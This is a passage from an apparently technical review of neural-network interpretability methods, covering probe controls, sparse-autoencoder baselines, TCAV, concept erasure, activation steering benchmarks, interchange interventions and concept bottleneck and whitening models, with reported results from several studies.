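Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues treat the altered pictures as rare but plausible examples. However, a horse pasted into a kitchen may have hard edges, the wrong lighting and an impossible size, and ResNet50 did not learn from pictures like that. These flaws could therefore cause a fall to 55% even if the probe does not rely on pasture.

Accuracy may drop because the network responds less strongly to the horse when the surroundings are unusual for a horse. The layer would then contain less information about the horse, and even a perfectly aligned direction would do worse. Accuracy may also drop because the scores shift. If pasting lowers every score by the same amount, all the photographs can end up below the threshold. Accuracy is then exactly 50%, even if each horse photograph still scores higher than each photograph without a horse.

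These doubts apply less to comparisons between probes, since all of them are tested on the same altered pictures. Pooled segmentation beats ordinary logistic regression by almost six points on those pictures, but loses by ten on the originals. So the choice of probe matters, but it is still unknown how much of the 28-point fall comes from reliance on the background.

The most direct control would be to paste each horse onto a different pasture, which would create the same edges and lighting errors but keep the usual surroundings. The background would be the cause if accuracy stayed near 83% there and fell only in kitchens and streets, while an equal drop on the new pasture would implicate the pasting. Choosing a new threshold for the altered pictures would show whether the scores had merely shifted. Training a new probe on altered pictures would show whether the layer still contained the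 information.

### Random labels as a control

Several years earlier, language researchers had asked a related question about whether a probe reads a property from the representation or learns the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a network that computes a vector for every word in a sentence. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun and verb.

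The control task assigns a random tag to every word in the vocabulary. If "horse" is tagged as an adverb, the correct answer for "horse" is "adverb" in every sentence. Grammar can't help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger one can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real parts of speech by just 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular method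 that randomly switches off units during training, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

Selectivity can also change the conclusions researchers draw from probes. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% compared with 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy because a probe can identify each word more easily from it.

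*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what the control measures. It gets part-of-speech tags by prompting a language model instead of fitting a separate classifier to its activations. This method reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its result on real ones, so it had the worst selectivity of the probes compared. The paper's other experiments contradicted that ranking. It argues that accuracy on random tags may not come from the probe alone, since the representation already contains the identity of each word.

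Random labels have a more basic limitation for the horse probe. Words recur, so a memorised tag for "horse" is useful in new sentences. But a random label for one photograph doesn't help predict the label of another, so any probe's control accuracy on new photographs would be about 50%. A pasture detector with 83% accuracy would then have a selectivity of 33 points, the same as a true horse detector with that accuracy. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the target property. That conclusion is too strong when another property predicts the same labels.

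The control works well when the only other explanations for a probe's accuracy are memorisation and chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests networks on artificial tasks with exact answers, such as parity. With labels shuffled between sequences, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy on parity, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

Researchers can also design the control around a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching each state (copying it into the model's computation) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states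 at the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A researcher could apply the same idea to photographs by shuffling the "horse" labels separately among pictures with pasture and pictures without it. A pasture detector would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, because the share of horses in each group stays the same. A probe would do better on the real labels only if it could distinguish horses within the groups. This method requires labels for pasture, and it rules out only the cues that somebody has thought to label.

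### Counting the bits needed for the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when *p* is 0.99.

One way to measure how hard a concept is for a probe to learn is to send the labels in blocks and count the bits. The first block takes 1 bit per yes-or-no label, because sender and receiver know nothing yet. Both then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to encode the next one, and retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until all the labels are sent. If the concept is easy to read, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the total is small. A probe that has to memorise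 each case needs more bits for the later blocks, so its total is larger even if it eventually becomes just as accurate.

The method measures both how well a probe performs and how much effort it takes to reach that performance. The paper reports that, unlike control tasks, the method doesn't require tuning the probe's size and training, and demonstrates this with a probe that has low selectivity under its default settings.

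Even a short code does not prove that a probe has learned the right concept. If 90% of the horses and 10% of the other photographs show pasture, a probe that detects only pasture can eventually encode each label in about 0.47 bits. It may also learn this quickly, because pasture is easy to recognise. A description length of, say, 500 bits for 1,000 photographs would show that something useful is easy to read from the representation, but not whether it is the horse or the pasture.

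### Untrained networks and random features

Another old control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, its success is not evidence of what the network learned. For example, an untrained image network could preserve how green a photograph is, which would be enough for a probe to recognise many horse pictures. Hewitt and Liang recommend using this baseline together with control tasks. They cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman showing that limiting the probe's training examples helps distinguish trained representations from random ones.

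Comparing trained models with random ones has become important for sparse autoencoders, which find directions that are named only afterwards. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of many sizes and on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders for trained and random models scored similarly on reconstruction and on how well an automatic procedure could explain their features.

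Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. When some directions were much more frequent than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered directions were mostly the most frequent ones, so an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well could still miss a rare concept.

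In a real language model nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions *d*<sub>j</sub> stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
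- In the frozen encoder, the vectors *w*<sub>j</sub>, which determine what a feature responds to, stay random. The activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.

The table gives results for one common design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 features active on average. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a labelled concept such as sentiment or a profession. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering other facts.

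| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On an automatic test of whether features have a clear verbal description, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual scores can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They explain the probing results by noting that, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

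"Match" is too strong a word, though. In 30 comparisons across two models and several designs, full training was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

The baselines also aren't as random as they sound. The probing test uses feature strengths, which the encoder computes, and the frozen-decoder version has a trained encoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter comparison for this test, at 0.638 against 0.721. The soft-frozen version's cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can then reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, a strong resemblance in 2,304 dimensions. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible cosine to 0.31. Probing accuracy was still 0.637 and the editing score 0.681 under that tighter limit, so the central criticism still holds.

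Some of the gaps are also close to the measurement noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used different random seeds to score one autoencoder repeatedly. It was trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For one-feature probing on five datasets, he found that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The frozen decoder's deficit of 0.029 is smaller than that, while the frozen encoder's deficit of 0.083 is well above it. In a newer version of the test with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

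Chanin also examined a benchmark for spurious correlations. It trains a deliberately biased probe, for instance on texts in which all the doctors are men, and then deletes the autoencoder features most associated with gender. The score is the amount of bias that disappears. With 500 features deleted, the score fell as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. He advises against using this benchmark to evaluate autoencoders.

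## How can one tell whether the network uses the concept?

Even a probe that finds exactly the right concept shows only that the information is available. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give this limitation as one reason for building concepts into a model during training. To tell whether a finished network uses a concept, the researcher has to change something and see how the output responds.

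### Information that the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested how well probes can decode a concept that a network does not need for its task. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. From about 393,000 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then froze both networks and fitted probes to tell past from present in new sentences.

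In one typical design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time for the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% for the other network. Guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects were similar, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the networks' word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still above chance, and the two networks still barely differed.

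The automatic rule for tense agreed with the benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time, so the selection probably included some present-tense sentences. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues generated pairs of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and trained a network to decide whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random position in half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe detected it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less information about the *c*, so a network with spare capacity may simply pass on part of its input.

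### Sensitivity to a small push

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in order to measure use. Suppose that *h* is a layer's activation for a photograph, *v* is the concept direction and *g*<sub>k</sub>(*h*) is the probability that the remaining layers give to class *k*. The directional derivative

*S* = ∇*g*<sub>k</sub>(*h*)·*v*

is the rate at which this probability rises as the activation moves along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which *S* is positive.

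ResNet50 suits this test because 117 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds. If the network has a general dog direction, a push along it should raise the output for these classes more than for the rest. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed the TCAV score of every class on photographs of dogs. The breeds scored about 70%, while most other classes stayed near the neutral 50%. The pattern held for every way of fitting the direction, and most of the difference between them was a small constant shift. Some related classes, such as primates, also scored higher than the rest, though less so with pooled probes.

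The score counts only the sign of the effect, so a push that raises "beagle" from 20% to 20.1% counts as much as one that doubles the probability. A score of 50% is also not always the right baseline. If the remaining layers were linear and *g*<sub>k</sub> were a raw class score instead of a probability, the gradient would be the same for all photographs, and even a random direction would score 0% or 100%. Kim and colleagues therefore compared each concept with directions fitted to random sets of pictures. In the dog experiment, the other classes provide a comparison.

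A high TCAV score shows that the output responds to this direction near activations the network actually produces. The direction may still not stand for dogs, because a direction for fur might also raise the outputs for dog breeds. A neutral score is harder to interpret. It may come from a poorly aligned direction, as the researchers suspect for the late layers mentioned earlier. TCAV also tests only a tiny change in the activations, so it can miss a concept that matters only above a certain level. For example, a ReLU that outputs zero does not respond until its input becomes positive.

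### Removing the concept

An erasure test removes the concept from the activations and measures how much worse the network does its task. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues fit a linear classifier for the concept and subtract each activation's component along the classifier's direction. They fit a new classifier to what remains and repeat the process until linear classifiers predict the concept no better than guessing. Deleting dozens of directions can harm a network regardless of what they represent, so a control run deletes the same number of random directions. In BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, a classifier's accuracy on a concept did not predict how much removing the concept hurt the model's performance.

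*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces the repeated fitting with a formula. It rests on a theorem that linear classifiers can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess exactly when the positives and the negatives have the same mean activation. For a yes-or-no concept with the difference of means *δ*, the erased activation is

*h*′ = *h* − [*δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*) / *δ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*δ*] *δ*,

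where *μ* is the mean and *Σ* the covariance of all activations. This makes the two means equal with the smallest average squared change.

In the earlier example of 20 photographs, the difference of means was (1, 0.8), with "horse" as the first neuron and "pasture" as the second. A simple version of the edit subtracts each activation's component along that direction, which also makes the means equal. It moves a horse on pasture from (1, 1) to about (−0.10, 0.12). This removes most of the pasture signal along with the horse signal, so the classifier would perform worse even if it had relied only on the pasture.

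The edit also leaves a lot of information about horses. Take the second entry minus 0.8 times the first, a score that the edit does not change:

| Photographs | Number | Score after erasure | Decision with threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on pasture | 9 | 0.2 | horse |
| Horse elsewhere | 1 | −0.8 | no horse (wrong) |
| Neither | 9 | 0 | no horse |
| Empty pasture | 1 | 1.0 | horse (wrong) |

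This linear rule still sorts 18 of the 20 photographs correctly. Logistic regression would not find it, because the two exceptions are so far on the wrong side that they would dominate the loss. The theorem is about the loss, not the number of correct decisions. A nonlinear layer could do even better than this rule, because the four kinds of photographs remain at four different points.

The concept may also survive elsewhere. A language model computes an activation for every word in every layer, and later layers can get information about "horse" from an earlier word that the researcher did not edit. Belrose and colleagues also tried erasing a concept at every layer in turn. This leaves fewer places where the concept can survive, but it also does more damage unrelated to the concept.

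If the network still does its task after the erasure, it did not need the linearly readable information in that place, though it may have another copy or read the concept nonlinearly. If the network fails, it needed something that the edit removed, which may or may not have been the pasture. Ravichander and colleagues also consider the first outcome more informative. In their view, a model that keeps its accuracy while the property is suppressed doesn't need the property, but a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the property was important.

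### Adding the concept

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction, *h*′ = *h* + *αv*, and checks whether the concept appears in the output. With a language model, the output is text generated while the edit is in place. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest early comparison of such methods, covers 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

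For every concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, another language model wrote 72 responses that mention it. Together with 72 ordinary responses, they formed the training set. Wu and colleagues then evaluated two abilities separately:

- Detection is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately difficult, because they use a related word in another sense.
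- For steering, a language model rates each generated answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the user's instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits in a small subspace) | – | 0.741 |
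| LoRA (small trained changes to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The numbers are averages over the four layers. For steering, the prompting method adds an instruction before the user's request. For detection, it uses a separate language model to rate the text.

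The linear probe is among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering. The difference of means detects equally well and steers more than twice as well, which fits the earlier advice to detect with a classifier and edit with the difference of means. In the two autoencoder rows, choosing the feature that detects the concept best raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but makes steering slightly worse.

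The high detection scores are less impressive than they look, because counting words, without access to the activations, reaches 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute the word-counting result to statistical regularities in machine-written text.

Prompting is also a positive control. The prompted model can write about the Golden Gate Bridge, so a failed edit doesn't mean the concept is missing from the model. The direction or the layer may be wrong, or the push may be so strong that it ruins the text. In the experiments, stronger pushes always made the answers less relevant. A successful edit shows that this direction can produce the concept, but the network may normally produce it in another way.

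### Do the poor steering scores hold up?

Several groups have argued that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that promote something in the output. For example, one feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately does nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 promotes words such as "hair" but is activated by other words. Amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

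To find features that promote particular words, they first compute which words a feature's direction should promote. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the probability of the most likely of those words. Features that respond to matching input words were common in the first half of the network, features that promote their words were common in the last third, and few features did both.

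With a strict threshold for this output score, autoencoder steering scored 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*. Filtering accounts for only part of the gain, because Arad and colleagues measured 0.293 and 0.387 without it. Filtering also appears to remove the hardest concepts from the average, since each concept in the benchmark comes from one feature. Prompting scored above 1.07 in both layers on the full list of concepts.

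In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed the labels instead. They matched autoencoder features to the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still not as well as prompting. Prompting improved too, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than an automatically written label.

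Jørgensen and Hansen's results partly conflict with those of Arad and colleagues. Both studies used the output score to select features, but in Jørgensen and Hansen's, leaving it out made only a modest difference, so features chosen just for detecting a topic steered surprisingly well. The studies may conflict because they define detection differently. Arad and colleagues looked for features that fire on particular words, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that are active throughout posts on a topic. Jørgensen and Hansen also used only layers 17 and 32 of a 42-layer model, so they left out the earliest layers, where output scores are close to zero.

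Other researchers improved the edit itself. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes the activations and found large changes at some words and almost none at others. Ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their replacement adds

*α* · ReLU(*w*·*h* + *b*) · *v*,

so the size of the push depends on the current activation. They trained *w*, *b* and *v* in all layers together to imitate the activations that a prompt produces. In layer 20 of the larger model's benchmark this scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model it scored 0.871 compared with 0.731, but the answers became noticeably less relevant.

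A wider evaluation reverses the ranking again. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. They measured how well each method expressed the concept and how it affected the model's language, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt without causing greater side effects overall. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the larger model's concept rating by 1.30 points, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

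These side effects matter for the claim that the network uses the concept. If a direction corresponded exactly to the network's own variable for the Golden Gate Bridge, pushing it should not affect arithmetic, apart from the distraction of having to mention a bridge. The more directly a method optimises the steered output, the less its success shows about how the network represented the concept beforehand. A difference of means that steers at 0.239 is therefore better evidence of that representation than a trained edit that steers at 1.120.

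### Swapping the concept between two inputs

An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction than steering does. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies the network's internal value for the concept from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. A hypothesis about how the output depends on the concept predicts the answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed this test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). If the network's answers match those of a simple program when the same swaps are made in both, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

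For example, a network receives two pairs of symbols and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching symbols or neither does. The hypothetical program computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and finally compares the two results.

| Input | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A, B B | yes | yes | yes |
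| Source: C D, E E | no | yes | no |
| Base with the source's value for the first pair | no | yes | no (predicted) |

If the part of the activation thought to store "first pair matches" does store it, copying that part from the source must change the network's answer to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. Its baseline depends on which inputs are chosen. For example, if half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, an edit that does nothing scores 50%.

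The concept may occupy a direction or a subspace instead of particular neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues described in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for that subspace. With *P* as the projection onto it, the swap is

*h*′ = *h*<sub>base</sub> + *P*(*h*<sub>source</sub> − *h*<sub>base</sub>).

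The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts *P* until the outputs match the program's predictions, and new pairs of inputs then test the result. (Developers can also use such swaps while training the network itself.)

With well-chosen pairs of inputs, a researcher can test what the variable represents as well as whether the network uses it. In the horse classifier, the researcher can copy the supposed horse value from a photograph of an empty pasture into a photograph of a street. The probability of "horse" should stay the same if the variable represents horses, but will rise if it tracks grass. Copying the value from a photograph of a horse in a stable should instead raise the probability if the variable represents horses and leave it unchanged if it tracks grass. Steering along a single fixed direction does not distinguish a variable that represents horses from one that tracks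 grass.

High accuracy on new pairs shows that the subspace plays the role the program assigns to it, at least for inputs like those tested. Low accuracy may mean that the search covered the wrong layer, that it allowed too few dimensions, or that the network solves the problem differently. The method also requires a program, which is easy to write for matching symbols but not for sarcasm, because sarcasm has no agreed effect on the next word.

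### Activations that the network never produces

Any edit can put the network in a state that does not occur in normal operation. In the example of the 20 photographs, both neurons' activations always lie between 0 and 1. Steering the activations for a picture of a street by three times (1, 0.8) produces (3, 2.4). The later layers have never received such an input, so their response may have little to do with horses. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a form of controlled damage to the model.

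Heyman and Vandeputte offer indirect evidence of how large the problem is. They measured the distance between the change that steering makes to the activations and the change that a successful prompt makes, then divided it by the size of the prompt's change. The result is 0 if steering imitates the prompt perfectly and 1 if there is no steering. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, several methods that edit one layer scored above 1 in that layer, meaning that they moved the activations further from the prompted ones. In later layers the values fell below 1, so the rest of the network partly corrected the edit.

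The comparison shows that an edit can produce a trait without recreating the state that prompting for the trait produces. It doesn't prove that the steered states can't occur without steering, because a prompt is only one natural way to elicit a trait, and different prompts for sycophancy also produce different activations.

Interchange interventions reduce this risk because the copied value comes from a real input and so has a realistic size. Its combination with the network's other activations can still be new, for instance when a value from an image of a horse in a stable is copied into the processing of an underwater scene.

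### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a less obvious problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose that a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when there is a horse and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second could raise the probability of "horse", but it is 0 for every photograph, so this pathway is dormant. Neither neuron contributes to the network's ordinary decisions about horses, which it makes through some other route.

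We now swap the component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from the source into the base. The source shows a horse and has the activation (1, 0). The base shows a street and has the activation (0, 0). The component is 1/√2 for the source and 0 for the base, so the swap adds (1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5) to the base. This raises the second neuron to 0.5, which switches on the dormant pathway and moves the output towards "horse". The test therefore appears to confirm a horse variable that the network never uses.

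The mixture correlates with horses because of the first neuron and affects the output because of the second. A search that rewards only the right output, such as distributed alignment search, can find such mixtures. Makelov and colleagues reported examples in GPT-2, including one in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something.

The toy example also suggests a check, which is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and repeat the swap with the rest. Here, only the second neuron remains, and it is 0 in both photographs, so the swap changes nothing and the apparent horse variable disappears. For a genuine variable, the remaining part would still differ between the photographs and still affect the output.

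In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that the formal definition of the illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept, so a test based on it can reject good explanations. They also attribute the reported examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Their reply does not refute the two-neuron arithmetic. The two groups disagree about how often real networks contain such a combination, and whether every direction with an unread component deserves suspicion.

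## How can training give a concept a fixed place in the network?

A search of a finished network can end at a dormant pathway because nobody knows in advance where the network represents a concept. Developers who control the training can choose that location. They can force all information through labelled concepts, rotate a layer so that its axes match concepts, pull the representations of labelled examples towards a chosen direction, or train the network on swaps of a concept between inputs.

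### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, take an ordinary network, resize one layer to *k* units and assign each unit one of *k* labelled concepts. The layers up to this point compute the concept predictions *g*(*x*) from the input *x*. The layers after it compute the output *f*(*g*(*x*)) and receive nothing else. Every training example needs the correct output *y* and a label *c*<sub>j</sub> for each concept. There are three ways to train the two parts:

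- Independent training teaches *g* to predict the concept labels from the input and teaches *f* to predict the output from the true labels. In the finished model, *f* receives the predictions of *g* instead.
- Sequential training teaches *g* first and then trains *f* on its predictions, so *f* can adapt to the typical mistakes of *g*.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L<sub>task</sub>(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> L<sub>concept</sub>(*g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*), *c*<sub>j</sub>).

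The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors relative to output errors. As λ approaches 0, the joint model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) warns that results depend heavily on the choice of λ.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as black wings. In the table, the X-ray columns give the root mean square error, and the bird columns give the share of wrong answers. The ordinary network's concept errors come from linear probes.

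| Model | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays, but it increased error on birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Ten medical concepts may be enough for the X-ray task because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade.

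The low error on bird attributes doesn't prove that the network detects each attribute in the image. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network that recognises a crow by its beak can then predict this label correctly without looking at the wings.

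Another experiment suggests that the concepts do help against misleading backgrounds. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2%. Each species had appeared against only one type of background in training, but an attribute such as black wings had appeared against many, because several species share it. Koh and colleagues caution that the advantage depends on the concepts and on how the backgrounds change.

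### Correcting a concept by hand

A user can overwrite a wrong concept prediction in a bottleneck model. If the model mistakes a blemish on an X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the "bone spur" value and have *f* recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

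The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best after the researchers corrected all ten concepts, because its second part had learned from true labels, which the corrections supply. One joint X-ray model, trained with λ = 0.01, became slightly worse when the researchers entered the true values. Its units had diverged from the labelled concepts, so *f* had learned to use different values. A concept unit can therefore have a fixed place and a clear name while the rest of the network uses its values to represent something else.

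In the joint and sequential bird models, *f* receives unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so a corrected "yes" has no obvious numerical value. The researchers used the 95th percentile of the unit's scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Feeding probabilities to *f* made corrections work better but raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

These simulations give an optimistic picture of human help. Koh and colleagues point out that they assume experts never misidentify a concept and every bird matches its species' labels. The corrected X-ray values also contain part of the answer, since radiologists used those concepts to assign the grade.

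Corrections work only because the output has no source of information other than the concepts. Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with an additional loss for predicting the concepts. It had the lowest error on the bird task, 16.2%, but its output doesn't depend on its concept predictions, so editing them has no effect. A side channel that gives *f* access to the input as well as the concepts creates a similar problem. If the user sets "horse" to zero, the side channel may still pass on information about the horse.

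### Concept whitening

A bottleneck needs concept labels for the training examples and enough concepts to do the task. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) avoids both requirements by reserving some of a layer's axes for concepts and leaving the rest free. It replaces one of the network's normalisation layers with a two-step module.

Whitening shifts the activations so that their mean is zero, removes the correlations between axes and gives every axis a variance of 1. For an activation *h*, the result is

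ψ(*h*) = *W*(*h* − *μ*), with *W*ᵀ*W* = *Σ*⁻¹,

where *μ* is the mean and *Σ* the covariance of the activations. If the activations form a long, thin cloud, whitening makes it round. In a thin cloud, examples of two unrelated concepts can lie in nearly the same direction from the centre, which makes the concepts look alike.

A round cloud stays round when it turns, so the module is free to rotate it. It looks for perpendicular axes *q*₁, *q*₂, … of length 1 such that the examples of concept *j* score as high as possible on axis *q*<sub>j</sub>:

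maximise Σ<sub>j</sub> mean<sub>examples of concept *j*</sub> *q*<sub>j</sub>·ψ(*h*), subject to *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*.

The columns of *Q* are the axes, and the constraint keeps them perpendicular and of length 1. Without it, the module could raise the scores simply by making the axes longer. Training alternates between two updates:

1. On pictures from the main task, the ordinary classification loss updates the network's weights while *Q* stays fixed. The module keeps running averages of *μ* and *W*.
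2. After every 20 batches, the module processes examples of each concept and turns *Q* to raise their scores. All other weights stay fixed, and the update rule keeps the axes exactly perpendicular.

The classification update uses no concept labels and the rotation uses no class labels, so the two kinds of labels can come from different datasets. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise places such as bedrooms and airfields. For concept examples, they cropped objects such as beds and airplanes from COCO, a separate collection of annotated photographs. The drawback of using a separate dataset is that anything the crops have in common, such as tight framing, can also influence the axis.

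After one more pass through the training data, four image networks stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy. ResNet50, for example, went from 54.7% to 54.9%, and the smaller ResNet18 went from 54.5% to 53.9%.

The rotation can only find an axis for information that the layer already contains, because the concept examples never train the earlier layers. In the second layer of ResNet18, the "airplane" axis responded most to white or grey objects on a blue background. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on it than on the "bed" axis. In the sixteenth layer, the highest-scoring pictures on the "airplane" axis did show airplanes. An axis may therefore detect something other than the concept the developer assigned to it.

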